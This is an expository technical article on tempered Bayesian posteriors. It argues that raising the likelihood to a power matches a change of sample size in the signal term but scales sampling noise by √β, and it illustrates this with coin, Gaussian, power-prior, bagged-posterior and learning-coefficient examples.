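# Tempered posteriors as stand-ins for dataset size in theories of neural network learning

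## Posteriors, temperature and sample size

Bayesian inference uses data to produce a probability distribution, called the posterior, over all the possible settings of a model, whereas ordinary training produces a single setting. To get a tempered posterior, one raises the probability of the data to a power β before combining it with prior assumptions. β is called an inverse temperature, a term borrowed from physics. In the formula, setting β to 2 is the same as counting every observation twice, and setting it to one half is the same as giving every observation half its weight. Many theories of neural networks, and many experiments on them, therefore treat a change of temperature as if it were a change in the amount of data.

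### From a coin to a network

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability w, and ten tosses give seven heads. For each candidate value of w, the *likelihood* is the probability of getting exactly those tosses, $w^7(1-w)^3$. The *prior* is the distribution over w that one held before tossing; take a flat one, with every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by a constant so that the result sums to one:

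$$\text{posterior}(w) = \frac{\text{prior}(w)\times\text{likelihood}(w)}{Z}.$$

For the coin this gives a beta distribution, which peaks at 0.7 and has a standard deviation of about 0.13. (Beta priors and coin tosses are one of the textbook "conjugate" pairs that Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, list, meaning that the posterior stays in the same family as the prior.)

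To predict the next toss, a Bayesian averages the predictions from all values of w, weighted by the posterior, instead of using only the value at the peak. Here the average is 8/12, or about 0.67. It is below the peak of 0.7 because many smaller values of w are still plausible after ten tosses.

In a neural network w stands for all the weights at once, perhaps millions of numbers, and the model assigns a probability $p(y\mid x,w)$ to each output y given an input x. Baldock and Marzari (2019), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, work with classifiers of handwritten digits, where the likelihood is the product, over all training images, of the probability that the network gives to the right digit. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, so one takes logarithms and averages. The result is the *training loss*,

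$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w),$$

where n is the sample size, the number of independent examples drawn. The likelihood is then exactly $\exp(-nL_n(w))$, and writing $\varphi(w)$ for the prior, the posterior is proportional to $\varphi(w)\exp(-nL_n(w))$.

The training loss L_n(w) measures fit to the examples in the dataset. The *population loss* L(w), which is usually what matters, is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. The two can differ substantially. If the coin above is actually fair, w = 0.7 has a training loss of 0.61 and a population loss of 0.78, while for w = 0.5 both losses are 0.69, so w = 0.7 fits the observed flips better but predicts new ones worse. The difference between L_n and L is *sampling noise*, and it shrinks as n grows.

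### Raising the likelihood to a power

Tempering inserts one number into the posterior:

$$p_\beta(w) \propto \varphi(w)\,\exp(-n\beta L_n(w)).$$

At β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Values above 1 give a *cold* posterior and values below 1 a *warm* one, since the temperature T is 1/β. For the coin with seven heads in ten, tempering turns seven heads and three tails into 7β heads and 3β tails, fractions allowed:

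| β | nβ | Predicted chance of heads | Standard deviation of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| → ∞ | → ∞ | 0.70 | 0 |

In general, the tempered posterior approaches the prior as β goes to 0, and concentrates on the parameters that best fit the training data as β goes to infinity. Only one parameter value fits best in the coin example, but a network usually has a whole set of them, because many different weight settings produce the same predictions.

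*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) gives an identity for how posterior averages change with β between the ends. The rate of change of the average of a quantity f equals the covariance, under the tempered posterior, between f and the log-likelihood. If f is the training loss L_n, that rate is −n times its variance, which can't be positive, so cooling (raising β) never raises the average training loss. If f is the population loss L, the rate is −n times the covariance of L with L_n, which can have either sign. Cooling raises the average population loss where parameters that fit the sample better do worse on fresh data, as with the fair coin between 0.5 and 0.7.

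*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the tempered posterior is also the solution to an optimization problem. Among all distributions over w, it minimizes the sum of the average of nL_n(w) and 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another). The penalty for moving away from the prior therefore shrinks as β grows.

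Probabilities raised to a power generally no longer add up to one. With w = 0.7 and β = 2, the coin's two outcomes get 0.49 and 0.09, so $p^\beta$ is not a probability model of the data until it is rescaled. The tempered posterior still exists, at least for classification, where the likelihood never exceeds one and the normalizing constant therefore stays finite. In regression with Gaussian noise of known variance σ², the rescaling does not change the posterior, and Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) show in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* that tempering the likelihood amounts to dividing the noise variance by β. In this case β can also be interpreted as a change in the assumed noise, without any extra data. For example, β = 4 gives the same posterior as keeping the data fixed and assuming that the noise has half the standard deviation.

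### Tempering the prior as well

Some researchers raise only the likelihood to the power β, while others raise both the likelihood and the prior. The terminology is inconsistent. Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, calls the first "tempered" and the second "cold", while Ng and colleagues define "tempered posteriors" with both factors raised. Only the likelihood version multiplies n by β and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged, so the unqualified term "tempered posterior" is best reserved for that version, with *full tempering* for the other.

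For the usual choice of prior in a Bayesian neural network, a Gaussian centred on zero, the two are closely related. Let the prior have variance s², so that its logarithm is $-\|w\|^2/(2s^2)$ plus a constant. Multiplying by β gives

$$-\frac{\beta\,\|w\|^2}{2s^2} = -\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\,(s^2/\beta)},$$

which is the logarithm of another Gaussian, of variance s²/β, or Ts². Full tempering with prior variance s² is therefore the same thing as likelihood tempering with prior variance Ts². With a flat prior inside a box, the kind that Baldock and Marzari use, a power changes nothing and the two versions coincide.

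Full tempering is equivalent to tempering only the likelihood up to a rescaled prior variance, but that rescaling can matter. At T = 1/100, full tempering multiplies the weight of the data by 100 and also makes the prior ten times narrower in standard deviation. A hundredfold larger dataset would change only the weight of the data. Sweeping the temperature under full tempering with s² fixed therefore changes two things at once, so it is not a clean test of temperature against sample size if the results depend on the prior. The limits also differ. At T = 0, full tempering selects the parameters that maximize prior times likelihood instead of likelihood alone, and at very high temperatures it flattens the Gaussian prior instead of restoring it.

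### Energy and free energy

The word "temperature" comes from statistical mechanics, in which a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited* (Biehl, 2021) applies the same formula to networks, with the weight vector as the state and the total loss over the training set as the energy. The tempered posterior results from taking nL_n(w) as the energy and using the prior as the density of states in weight space.

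LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, define energy and temperature differently. Their energy is the average loss L_n(w), and their inverse temperature is the sample size. The intuition is that a small sample leaves many parameter values compatible with the data, just as a hot system moves among many states. As the sample grows, the compatible values concentrate near the true one, just as a cooling system settles near its ground state. They note that this is one of at least two proposals for what temperature should correspond to in statistics.

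One more quantity from physics is needed, the *free energy*, which is minus the logarithm of the posterior's normalizing constant:

$$F = -\log\int \varphi(w)\,\exp(-n\beta L_n(w))\,dw.$$

Biehl divides F by β, and LaMont and Wiggins divide theirs by the sample size, so numbers from different papers need converting before comparison. For the coin at β = 1, the integral equals 1/1320 and F is 7.19. The best-fitting value of w accounts for 6.11 of that, which is ten times its training loss. The remaining 1.08 arises because w is not known in advance and most of the flat prior sits on values that fit less well. In large samples this term grows in proportion to log n, and the constant of proportionality is called the learning coefficient.

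The same integral taken over one region of parameter space gives that region's free energy, and regions with lower free energy have more posterior mass. In the coin example, the region where w is above one half has 89% of the posterior mass at β = 1 and 96% at β = 2. A region can have low free energy because its best parameters fit closely, or because it contains very many parameters that fit tolerably. Raising β gives more weight to close fit.

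### Drawing from a tempered posterior

For a network nobody can compute these integrals exactly, so researchers draw samples of w from the posterior and average over them. The usual tool is *Langevin sampling*, which is gradient descent with noise added on purpose. One starts from some w and repeats the update

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_n(w) - \nabla\log\varphi(w)\Big) + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } \epsilon.$$

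The gradient terms push w toward good fit and high prior probability. Without noise, w would settle in the nearest minimum. The noise keeps moving it out of minima, and if the steps are small, over a long run w spends time in each region in proportion to its tempered posterior mass. A larger β strengthens the pull of the data while the noise stays the same. Equivalently, one can keep that pull fixed and scale the noise variance by T, so "temperature" is a fair name for T.

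Calculating the gradient over the whole dataset at every step takes a lot of compute, so stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses a small random batch of examples instead. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, identify two errors that remain in practice: the random batches add noise of their own, and steps of finite size only approximate a continuous-time process. Samples from early in a run also depend on the starting point, so researchers normally discard them. Any experiment that varies β with SGLD is subject to these errors, and the sampler's actual temperature may differ from the nominal one.

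### The exchange in two directions

In the update above, β appears only in the product nβ. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, draw the natural conclusion that β is a multiplier on the effective size of the dataset, with β = 2 amounting to updating twice on each example. Call m = nβ the *effective sample size*. (The same phrase has an unrelated use in the sampling literature, where it measures how correlated successive draws are.)

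Tempering might imitate a smaller or a larger dataset. For example, 10,000 examples at β = 0.1 might imitate 1,000 examples, and 1,000 examples at β = 10 might imitate 10,000. The second would be very useful if it held, because it would not require collecting the other 9,000 examples.

Several research communities rely on some form of the exchange:

- Physicists of learning, following Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, study networks at very high temperature because the mathematics becomes easy there, and let the number of examples grow like 1/β to make up for the weaker influence of each one. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (2019) does this for networks with a hidden layer.
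- Users of singular learning theory, the statistics of models in which different parameters can give the same predictions, choose a temperature when they sample around a trained network and, like Hoogland and colleagues, read the choice as an adjusted dataset size.
- Researchers in Bayesian deep learning mostly go up. Wenzel and colleagues describe T < 1 as equivalent to replicating the dataset 1/T times, and they object to it on those grounds, even though their networks predicted better that way (the "cold posterior effect").

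Statisticians who work on misspecified models, those that can't match the true source of the data exactly, more often set β below 1. *Differentially Private Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2019) reports Miller and Dunson's result that if the data need only be close to what the model would generate, within a tolerance drawn from an exponential distribution of rate a, the posterior is approximately a tempered one with β = 1/(1 + n/a). The effective sample size nβ then levels off at a as n grows. With a = 100, ten thousand observations count as about 99. Statisticians temper the posterior here because they distrust the model, not to simulate a smaller experiment.

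In the coin example, seven heads in ten tosses at β = 10 give the same posterior as seventy heads in a hundred. But a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten about 17% of the time, and seventy or more in a hundred only about four times in 100,000. Even this simple case calls for caution, because cooling an unlucky small sample produces a confident posterior around 0.7 that a hundred real tosses of a fair coin would almost never produce.

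## Where sample size and temperature enter the posterior, and where they part

Cooling the coin's posterior amplifies the misleading part of the data along with the informative part. This happens in any model, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate after splitting the training loss into a part due to the data source and a part due to which examples were sampled.

### Signal and noise in the exponent

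A posterior depends on the loss only through differences between parameters. Adding a constant to the loss of every w multiplies the unnormalized posterior by the same factor everywhere, which normalization cancels. We can therefore choose a reference parameter w₀, such as one with the lowest population loss, and in this derivation use L_n(w) and L(w) to mean the loss of w minus the loss of w₀.

L_n(w) is then an average of n independent numbers, each measuring how much worse w predicts one example than w₀ does. The average has expectation L(w), and its deviations shrink like 1/√n:

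$$L_n(w)=L(w)+\frac{\xi_n(w)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here ξ_n(w) is the sampling noise, rescaled so that its size no longer depends on n. It has mean zero, and its variance v(w) is the variance of the loss difference on a single example. Multiplying by nβ gives the exponent of the tempered posterior (up to its sign):

$$n\beta L_n(w)=n\beta L(w)+\beta\sqrt n\,\xi_n(w).$$

A genuine dataset of m examples at β = 1 gives

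$$mL_m(w)=mL(w)+\sqrt m\,\xi_m(w).$$

When m = nβ, the first terms, the signal, agree exactly, but the noise terms differ because β√n equals √β · √m. The tempered posterior therefore has √β times the noise of a posterior from m real examples, which is too little when it is warm (β < 1) and too much when it is cold (β > 1). With 10,000 examples at β = 0.1, the noise coefficient is 10, compared with about 32 for 1,000 real examples. With 1,000 examples at β = 10, it is about 316, compared with 100 for 10,000 real examples.

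For a concrete case, compare w = 0.5 and w = 0.7 for a coin that is in fact fair. On an average toss, 0.5 has the higher log-probability by 0.087, but the difference varies from toss to toss with a standard deviation of 0.42. Adding up over tosses and multiplying by β gives the log-evidence for the right value over the wrong one:

| Data | Expected evidence for 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
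| 10 tosses, β = 1 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| 100 tosses, β = 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 100 tosses, β = 1 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 tosses, β = 10 | 8.7 | 13 |

The signal-to-noise ratio is √n · L(w)/√v(w). β cancels out of it, so changing the temperature cannot make a sample more or less reliable. At any β, ten tosses of a fair coin favor a heads probability of 0.7 over 0.5 if seven or more are heads, which happens 17% of the time. A hundred tosses favor 0.7 only if 61 or more are heads, which happens 1.8% of the time.

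How much the discrepancy matters depends on the size of β. If the model can match the data source, then near the best parameters v(w) is about twice L(w) (for the two coin values, 0.18 against 0.17). Take a parameter with mL(w) = 1, one that m examples have only begun to rule out. The noise in its exponent has a standard deviation of about √(2β). At β = 0.01 this is 0.14, small beside a signal of 1, and the tempered posterior is close to

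$$\varphi(w)\,\exp(-mL(w)),$$

which is what m examples would give if they were perfectly representative. At β = 1 noise and signal are comparable, as they are for any real dataset at this scale. At β = 100 the noise is about 14, and which parameters survive is largely a matter of which examples were in the sample. A very warm posterior thus resembles a small dataset with the luck taken out, and a very cold one resembles a large dataset with far too much luck left in.

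The √β rule requires only that the examples are independent and come from one source, and that v(w) is finite. It holds even if the model is wrong or the usual quadratic approximation fails.

The same difference appears in the analogy with physics. LaMont and Wiggins, who identify sample size with inverse temperature, treat the data as "quenched disorder" and average their thermodynamic quantities over it. Quenched disorder is the physicists' term for randomness frozen into a material, such as the positions of impurities in a metal. Cooling a metal leaves its impurities in place, but collecting more data changes the disorder.

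### The mean of a Gaussian

In one model everything comes out exactly. Suppose the examples are draws from a Gaussian with unknown mean μ and variance 1, the model knows the variance, and the prior on the mean w is flat. Write $\bar y_n$ for the sample mean. The loss differences are

$$L(w)=\tfrac12(w-\mu)^2,\qquad \xi_n(w)=-(w-\mu)\,\sqrt n\,(\bar y_n-\mu),$$

so a single random number, the error of the sample mean, determines the noise for all w at once. Completing the square shows that the tempered posterior is a Gaussian with center $\bar y_n$ and variance 1/(nβ).

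The width of this posterior is therefore 1/√(nβ), just what nβ examples would give. Its center is the mean of the n examples actually drawn, and from one dataset to the next it scatters around μ by 1/√n, whatever β is. For real data at β = 1 the scatter and the width are equal. For a tempered posterior their ratio is √β. The three cases below all have an effective sample size of 100:

| Data | Width | Scatter of the center | How often the 95% interval contains μ |
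|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 1,000 examples, β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | almost always |
| 10 examples, β = 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 46% |

It is impossible to tell from just one of these posteriors which case it came from. The difference appears only when posteriors are compared across repeated datasets or with the true value.

A figure in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2023) illustrates a strongly cooled posterior well, although they drew it to make a different point. They took six datasets of 100 observations from a Gaussian with standard deviation 5 and fitted a model that assumes a standard deviation of 1. Tempering a Gaussian likelihood amounts to dividing its noise variance by β, so their posterior matches the correct model's at β = 25. The standard deviation of the posterior's center across datasets is five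 times the posterior's own standard deviation. Five of the six 95% intervals missed the true mean, and many pairs of posteriors had essentially no overlap.

Under Huggins and Miller's criterion, valid 95% intervals for the same quantity from two independent datasets must overlap at least 0.95² of the time, or about 90%. In the Gaussian model, intervals from a tempered posterior meet that bound for β up to about 2.8, but at β = 25 they overlap only 42% of the time.

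Regular models with many parameters behave the same way in large samples, with matrices in place of numbers. Let J be the curvature of the population loss at its minimum and I the covariance of the gradient of the loss on one example. As Huggins and Miller explain, the ordinary posterior has covariance J⁻¹/n, while the best-fitting parameter varies across datasets with covariance J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n. Tempering divides the posterior covariance by β but doesn't change how the best-fitting parameter varies. If the model is correct, I equals J and the two covariances agree at β = 1. If the model is misspecified, they usually differ, and some other β may bring the posterior's width closer to the actual variation. This is a reason to temper, but it is unrelated to imitating another sample size. For a neural network, J is typically not invertible, so these formulas don't apply, though the split into signal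 and noise still does.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, simulated the unit-variance Gaussian with 1,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes, raising the likelihood to powers from 0.01 to 100. As the power grows, which corresponds to cooling, the posterior collapses onto the sample mean of its dataset. This removes the posterior's width but not the error in that mean, so the predictions settle at whatever the mean implies, good or bad.

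### Copied examples and new ones

Squaring the likelihood gives the same product as listing every example twice, so β = 2 treats the copies as independent observations. Drawing n new examples gives a different result because their noise is independent of the old noise and partly cancels it. Adding two independent noise terms of size √n gives one of size √(2n), while doubling a single term gives 2√n, which is larger by a factor of √2, in line with the √β rule.

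In the Gaussian model, going from n to nβ real examples typically shifts the sample mean, and with it the posterior's center, by √(β − 1) times the tempered posterior's width. At β = 2 the shift is one width, which is tolerable. At β = 10 it is three widths, so the tempered posterior assigns almost no probability to the place where the real posterior's center would typically have been.

Coin tosses give a more extreme example. McLatchie and colleagues point out that after a run of only failures, the posterior cooled to zero temperature predicts that every future trial will fail. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing tails ten times in a row. Copying those ten tosses makes the posterior increasingly certain that heads never comes up, though one more real toss would have an even chance of landing heads and refuting it. Wenzel and colleagues object to this overcounting.

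Raising β and adding data differ for small changes in the same way as for large ones. Raising β by 1/n adds the weight of one example, but the posterior has already used the data being reweighted. To first order, this raises minus the log of the normalizing constant by the average training loss under the posterior. Adding one real example instead raises minus the log of the constant by the loss on that new example, as predicted from the others. LaMont and Wiggins use the effect of adding a real example to define a derivative with respect to sample size. They leave out each example in turn and average the results, which gives the leave-one-out estimate of prediction error.

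### Powers that stand for a number of samples

Statisticians used fractional powers of the likelihood as a stand-in for smaller samples well before the current interest in neural networks. This method leaves out the extra sampling noise that a smaller dataset would have, which is a defect for some of their purposes and convenient for others.

One purpose of raising the likelihood to a fractional power was to compare models when there is little prior information. Models are usually compared by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the data after averaging over their priors. With a flat prior on an unbounded parameter, this ratio contains an arbitrary constant. A standard solution is to use a training sample of m examples to turn the vague prior into a proper posterior, then compare the models on the remaining examples. The result depends on which m examples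 are chosen, so James Berger and Luis Pericchi proposed averaging over all possible training samples. O'Hagan (1995), in *Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison*, proposed replacing the likelihood of the training sample with the likelihood of all n examples raised to the power m/n, which removes the need to choose a training sample.

His simplest example shows what this replacement keeps and what it drops. One model fixes the mean of a unit-variance Gaussian at μ₀, and the other leaves it free with a flat prior. With a real training sample whose mean is $\bar y_m$, the Bayes factor B in favor of the fixed mean satisfies

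$$-2\log B=n(\bar y_n-\mu_0)^2-m(\bar y_m-\mu_0)^2-\log\frac nm.$$

The fractional version differs only in having $\bar y_n$ in place of $\bar y_m$. The last term, which favors the fixed-mean model for having one parameter fewer, is the same in both. So tempering gives the correct penalty for the extra parameter but leaves out the variation of the training mean around the full mean.

O'Hagan justifies this on the grounds that the two likelihoods approximate each other when m and n are both large. This is true relative to the terms that grow with n. But if μ₀ is the true mean, the two training terms still differ by an amount of order one however large m gets, because the training mean differs from the full mean by an amount comparable to the width of the training posterior.

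On real data the effect can be large. O'Hagan rescales fifteen measurements by Darwin, which include several outliers, and tests whether the mean is 1, using a single observation as the training sample. The Bayes factor in favor of that mean ranges from 3.85 to about 49,000, depending on which observation is used. The geometric average over all fifteen choices is about 20, and the fractional Bayes factor is 3.8. The last two differ only because of the sample variance, which is the noise in a training sample of size one. O'Hagan considers removing this noise an advantage because outliers no longer dominate the result, though he acknowledges that the result is not a genuine Bayes factor. He describes the power as an "idealized fraction of the data", which is roughly accurate.

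Medical statisticians had a different aim, to borrow from an earlier trial without trusting it fully. The *power prior* of Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, raises the likelihood of n₀ historical cases to a power a₀ between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the prior for the new study. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* gives the usual interpretation, that this includes a₀n₀ patients from the external study. For a yes-or-no outcome, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows that the historical counts are multiplied by a₀, as the coin's were by β. With 30 successes among 100 past patients and a₀ = 0.2, the prior contains 6 successes and 14 failures, whereas 20 actual patients from the same population might easily have had 4 successes, or 8.

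Ibrahim and Chen give the large-sample form of the power prior for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression. With a flat initial prior, it approaches a Gaussian centered at the full historical estimate, and its covariance is that of the full historical fit divided by a₀, as in the Gaussian example. When they simulated 200 historical cases and lowered the typical a₀, the prior flattened but its peaks barely moved.

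They also applied the method to an AIDS trial with 183 patients, using an earlier trial of 823 patients as historical data and letting the data inform a₀. With a₀ near 0.02, equivalent to about 16 past patients, the estimated treatment coefficient was −0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.35. With a₀ near 0.53, or about 436 past patients, it was −0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and only this second 95% interval excluded zero. The count a₀n₀ fairly describes how much weight the old trial has in that conclusion, but it doesn't account for how results from 436 actual patients would vary by chance.

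There is one setting in which the width of a power prior is exactly right. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, suppose that the two studies have different true means, each drawn from a common Gaussian with variance τ², with a flat prior on the common mean. If the historical observations have variance σ₀², the power prior gives the same posterior for the current mean as this hierarchical model when

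$$a_0=\frac{1}{1+2\tau^2n_0/\sigma_0^2}.$$

The discounted history then has variance σ₀²/n₀ + 2τ². The first term is the old study's sampling error, and the second is the expected squared gap between the two studies' true means. The posterior is wider than the old sample size would suggest because the old study estimates a mean that differs from the new one. The extra width represents this shift between studies rather than a smaller dataset.

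The coarsened posterior in Miller and Dunson's *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) has the same form. It is the tempered posterior with β = 1/(1 + n/a) from the previous section, used for data that may be a slightly corrupted copy of what the model would generate. The uncorrupted data would scatter around the model with a variance of order 1/n, and the tolerance for corruption adds about 1/a, so the effective sample size is 1/(1/n + 1/a). Chen and Ibrahim's formula is the same expression with a = σ₀²/(2τ²). Miller and Dunson explicitly interpret the power as adjusting the sample size from n to nβ.

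Their running example is a test of whether a coin is fair, with equal prior odds and a flat prior on the alternative. To tolerate corruption that moves the fraction of heads by about 0.02, they set a = 1,250. If 51% of the recorded tosses are heads, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair goes to zero as n grows. In the coarsened posterior, the data never count for more than 1,250 tosses, so that probability levels off at about 96%. If 56% are heads, which is well outside the tolerance, it levels off below 1%.

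A real experiment with 1,250 tosses would be less dependable than the coarsened posterior built from a very long record. With a true rate of 51%, the experiment would favor the unfair coin about 3% of the time, and with a true rate of 56%, it would favor the fair one about 5% of the time. The coarsened posterior avoids both errors because its center has almost no random variation. This suits Miller and Dunson's purpose, since small-sample noise would add nothing useful.

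### Putting the sampling noise back

A direct way to learn what a smaller dataset would have shown is to pick m of the n examples at random and discard the rest. In the Gaussian model, the mean of such a subset has variance 1/m − 1/n around the full mean. The warm posterior lacks exactly this variance, which brings the subset mean's total variance around μ to 1/m. Miller and Dunson mention taking random subsets of size a and combining the resulting posteriors in some way as a possible alternative to their power, but they do not pursue it. Different subsets of one dataset overlap, so they are not independent replications, but each is a genuine dataset of size m.

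No such repair exists for cold posteriors. Missing noise can be added at random, but only more examples can average out the noise already in the sample.

Huggins and Miller resample with replacement instead. Their *bagged posterior* draws many bootstrap datasets, each made of M picks from the n examples with repeats allowed, computes an ordinary posterior for each, and averages these posteriors. The covariance of the average is the sum of the typical covariance within each posterior and the covariance of the posterior means across resamples. In the unit-variance Gaussian model with a flat prior, this comes to

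$$\frac1M+\frac{s^2}{M},$$

where s² is the variance of the observed data. The 1/M is also the variance of a tempered posterior with β = M/n. The s²/M is sampling noise, which tempering leaves out, and it uses the variance of the actual data instead of the one the model assumes. For the six datasets with standard deviation 5, all six bagged intervals (with M = n) contained the true mean and all pairs of posteriors overlapped substantially.

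A single bootstrap dataset can also serve as an imitation of M real examples. Its noise has two independent sources, the original draw of n examples and the resampling. Together they come to √(1 + β) times the genuine amount, with β = M/n:

| β = m/n | Tempering | Random subset | Bootstrap dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 3.2 | impossible | 3.3 |

*Noise in the exponent, relative to a genuine dataset of size m.*

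For a dataset a tenth the size of the original, resampling produces nearly the right amount of noise, while tempering produces less than a third of the right amount. For a dataset ten times larger, the two methods are about equally bad, because a bootstrap dataset of that size consists mostly of copies of the original data points.

Averaging over the resamples gives a single distribution, the bagged posterior, which is centered near the full-data estimate and includes the sampling noise as extra width. The posterior from any one dataset of size M would be narrower and centered farther from that estimate. In a correct model with M = n, the bagged posterior has twice the variance of the ordinary posterior, and M = 2n is needed to make the variances match. The extra width does little harm to predictions when the model is correct. In Huggins and Miller's regression simulations, the ordinary posterior's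 average log-probability on test points was better by at most about 0.2 in the correctly specified cases, and the bagged posterior's was better by between 0.2 and nearly 10 in the misspecified ones.

For choosing between models rather than estimating parameters, their companion paper *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) recommends letting M become a vanishing fraction of n. A bootstrap dataset also most closely resembles a real small dataset in that range. However, a bagged posterior with a hundred resamples requires a hundred posterior calculations, while tempering requires only one. The hundred calculations are easy to run in parallel, but they still take a lot of computation for a large network.

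## Free energy and the count of effective parameters

Incorrect sampling noise distorts the free energy less than it distorts the posterior. The free energy depends mainly on how well the best parameters fit the data and on how much of parameter space fits nearly as well. The second quantity depends on n and β only through their product.

### The volume of nearly optimal parameters

Let w₀ be a parameter with the lowest population loss, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters whose population loss is within ε of that minimum. At effective sample size m = nβ, the factor exp(−nβL_n(w)) is nearly the same for all parameters whose excess loss is well below 1/m, and negligible for those well above it. The integral in the free energy therefore comes to roughly exp(−nβL_n(w₀)) times V(1/m). If V(ε) shrinks like a power ε^λ, then minus the logarithm of V(1/m) is λ log m. Watanabe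 (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the precise version for β = 1, and the calculation for tempered posteriors in the same paper has nβ in place of n:

$$F_n(\beta)=n\beta L_n(w_0)+\lambda\log(n\beta)-(\theta-1)\log\log(n\beta)+\text{bounded terms}.$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Its multiplicity θ is a whole number that equals 1 in regular models. θ seldom matters much because it enters through a log log n term, and log log n is only 2.6 when n is a million. "Bounded" means that the distribution of the remainder converges as n grows.

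In the region that contributes most to the integral, mL(w) is around 1 and the noise in the exponent has a standard deviation of about √(2β). For fixed β, this noise changes the integral by a factor that does not grow with n, so it shifts the free energy by a bounded amount while λ log m keeps growing. L_n(w₀) is also noisy, but its noise cancels from the posterior and from any comparison between models whose best predictions coincide.

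The coin model has one parameter, and λ = 1/2. With seven heads in ten tosses, the free energy exceeds ten times the lowest training loss by 1.08. At β = 10, or with seventy heads in a hundred tosses, the corresponding excess is 2.17. The increase of 1.09 is already close to λ log 10, which is 1.15.

In a regular model the best parameter is unique and the loss rises quadratically around it. The parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid. Its radii are proportional to √ε, so its volume in d dimensions is proportional to ε^{d/2}. The exponent λ is therefore d/2, half the number of parameters.

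Singular models have near-minimal loss over a larger share of their parameter space than regular models with the same number of parameters. For example, a tiny network predicts y = abx, with a and b each uniform between 0 and 1, and the true output is always zero. The excess loss is proportional to (ab)², so every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal. The pairs with (ab)² below 0.0001 make up 5.6% of the square. If the excess loss were proportional to a² + b² instead, the pairs with a² + b² below 0.0001 would make up only 0.008%. The network has two parameters, but its λ is 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one parameter.

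Mathematicians have worked out λ exactly for some larger models. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives a formula for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another, and extends the analysis to networks with ReLU units. The linear formula gives these values when every layer has ten units and there are no bias terms:

| Rank of the true map | λ, one hidden layer (200 weights) | λ, two hidden layers (300 weights) |
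|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| 5 | 47 | 46 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |

Half the weight count would be 100 for the shallower network and 150 for the deeper one. The extra layer adds a hundred weights but never raises λ, because it also adds more weight settings that produce the same map. λ depends on the true distribution as well as the architecture, so it can't be determined from the architecture alone.

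Watanabe's theorem assumes that the loss is an analytic function of the parameters. It also assumes that, near the optimum, the variance of the per-example loss difference is at most proportional to its mean. This second condition holds if the model can match the data source or is regular, but it can fail for a singular model that can't match the source. A neural network trained on natural images is probably such a model, so the theorem may not apply to it, but the expansion is still a well-motivated approximation.

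### Sample size as inverse temperature

LaMont and Wiggins take the resemblance to physics further than the free energy. With sample size as inverse temperature, every standard thermodynamic quantity acquires a statistical counterpart:

| Physics | Inference |
|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | Sample size n |
| Energy of a state | Training loss L_n(w) |
| Density of states | Prior |
| Partition function | Normalizing constant of the posterior |
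| Free energy | F/n |
| Average energy U | Loss in predicting a new example |
| Heat capacity | Learning capacity C |
| Gibbs entropy | Log of the number of models compatible with the data |

They define the last three by derivatives with respect to n, averaged over datasets. Using F for the free energy before division by n,

$$U=\frac{\partial F}{\partial n},\qquad C=-n^2\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial n}.$$

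The learning capacity C measures how quickly predictions improve with more data. If the free energy F is nL(w₀) + λ log n, then the predictive loss U is L(w₀) + λ/n and C is λ, so in large samples the learning capacity equals the learning coefficient. In a regular model each parameter adds 1/(2n) to the predictive loss. LaMont and Wiggins compare this to the equipartition theorem of physics, which assigns each degree of freedom a thermal energy of half the temperature.

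Equipartition fails in real materials when some degrees of freedom "freeze out", and the same thing happens here. For a Gaussian mean with d coordinates and a Gaussian prior that carries as much information as N₀ observations, the learning capacity is

$$C=\frac{d}{2\,(1+N_0/n)^2}.$$

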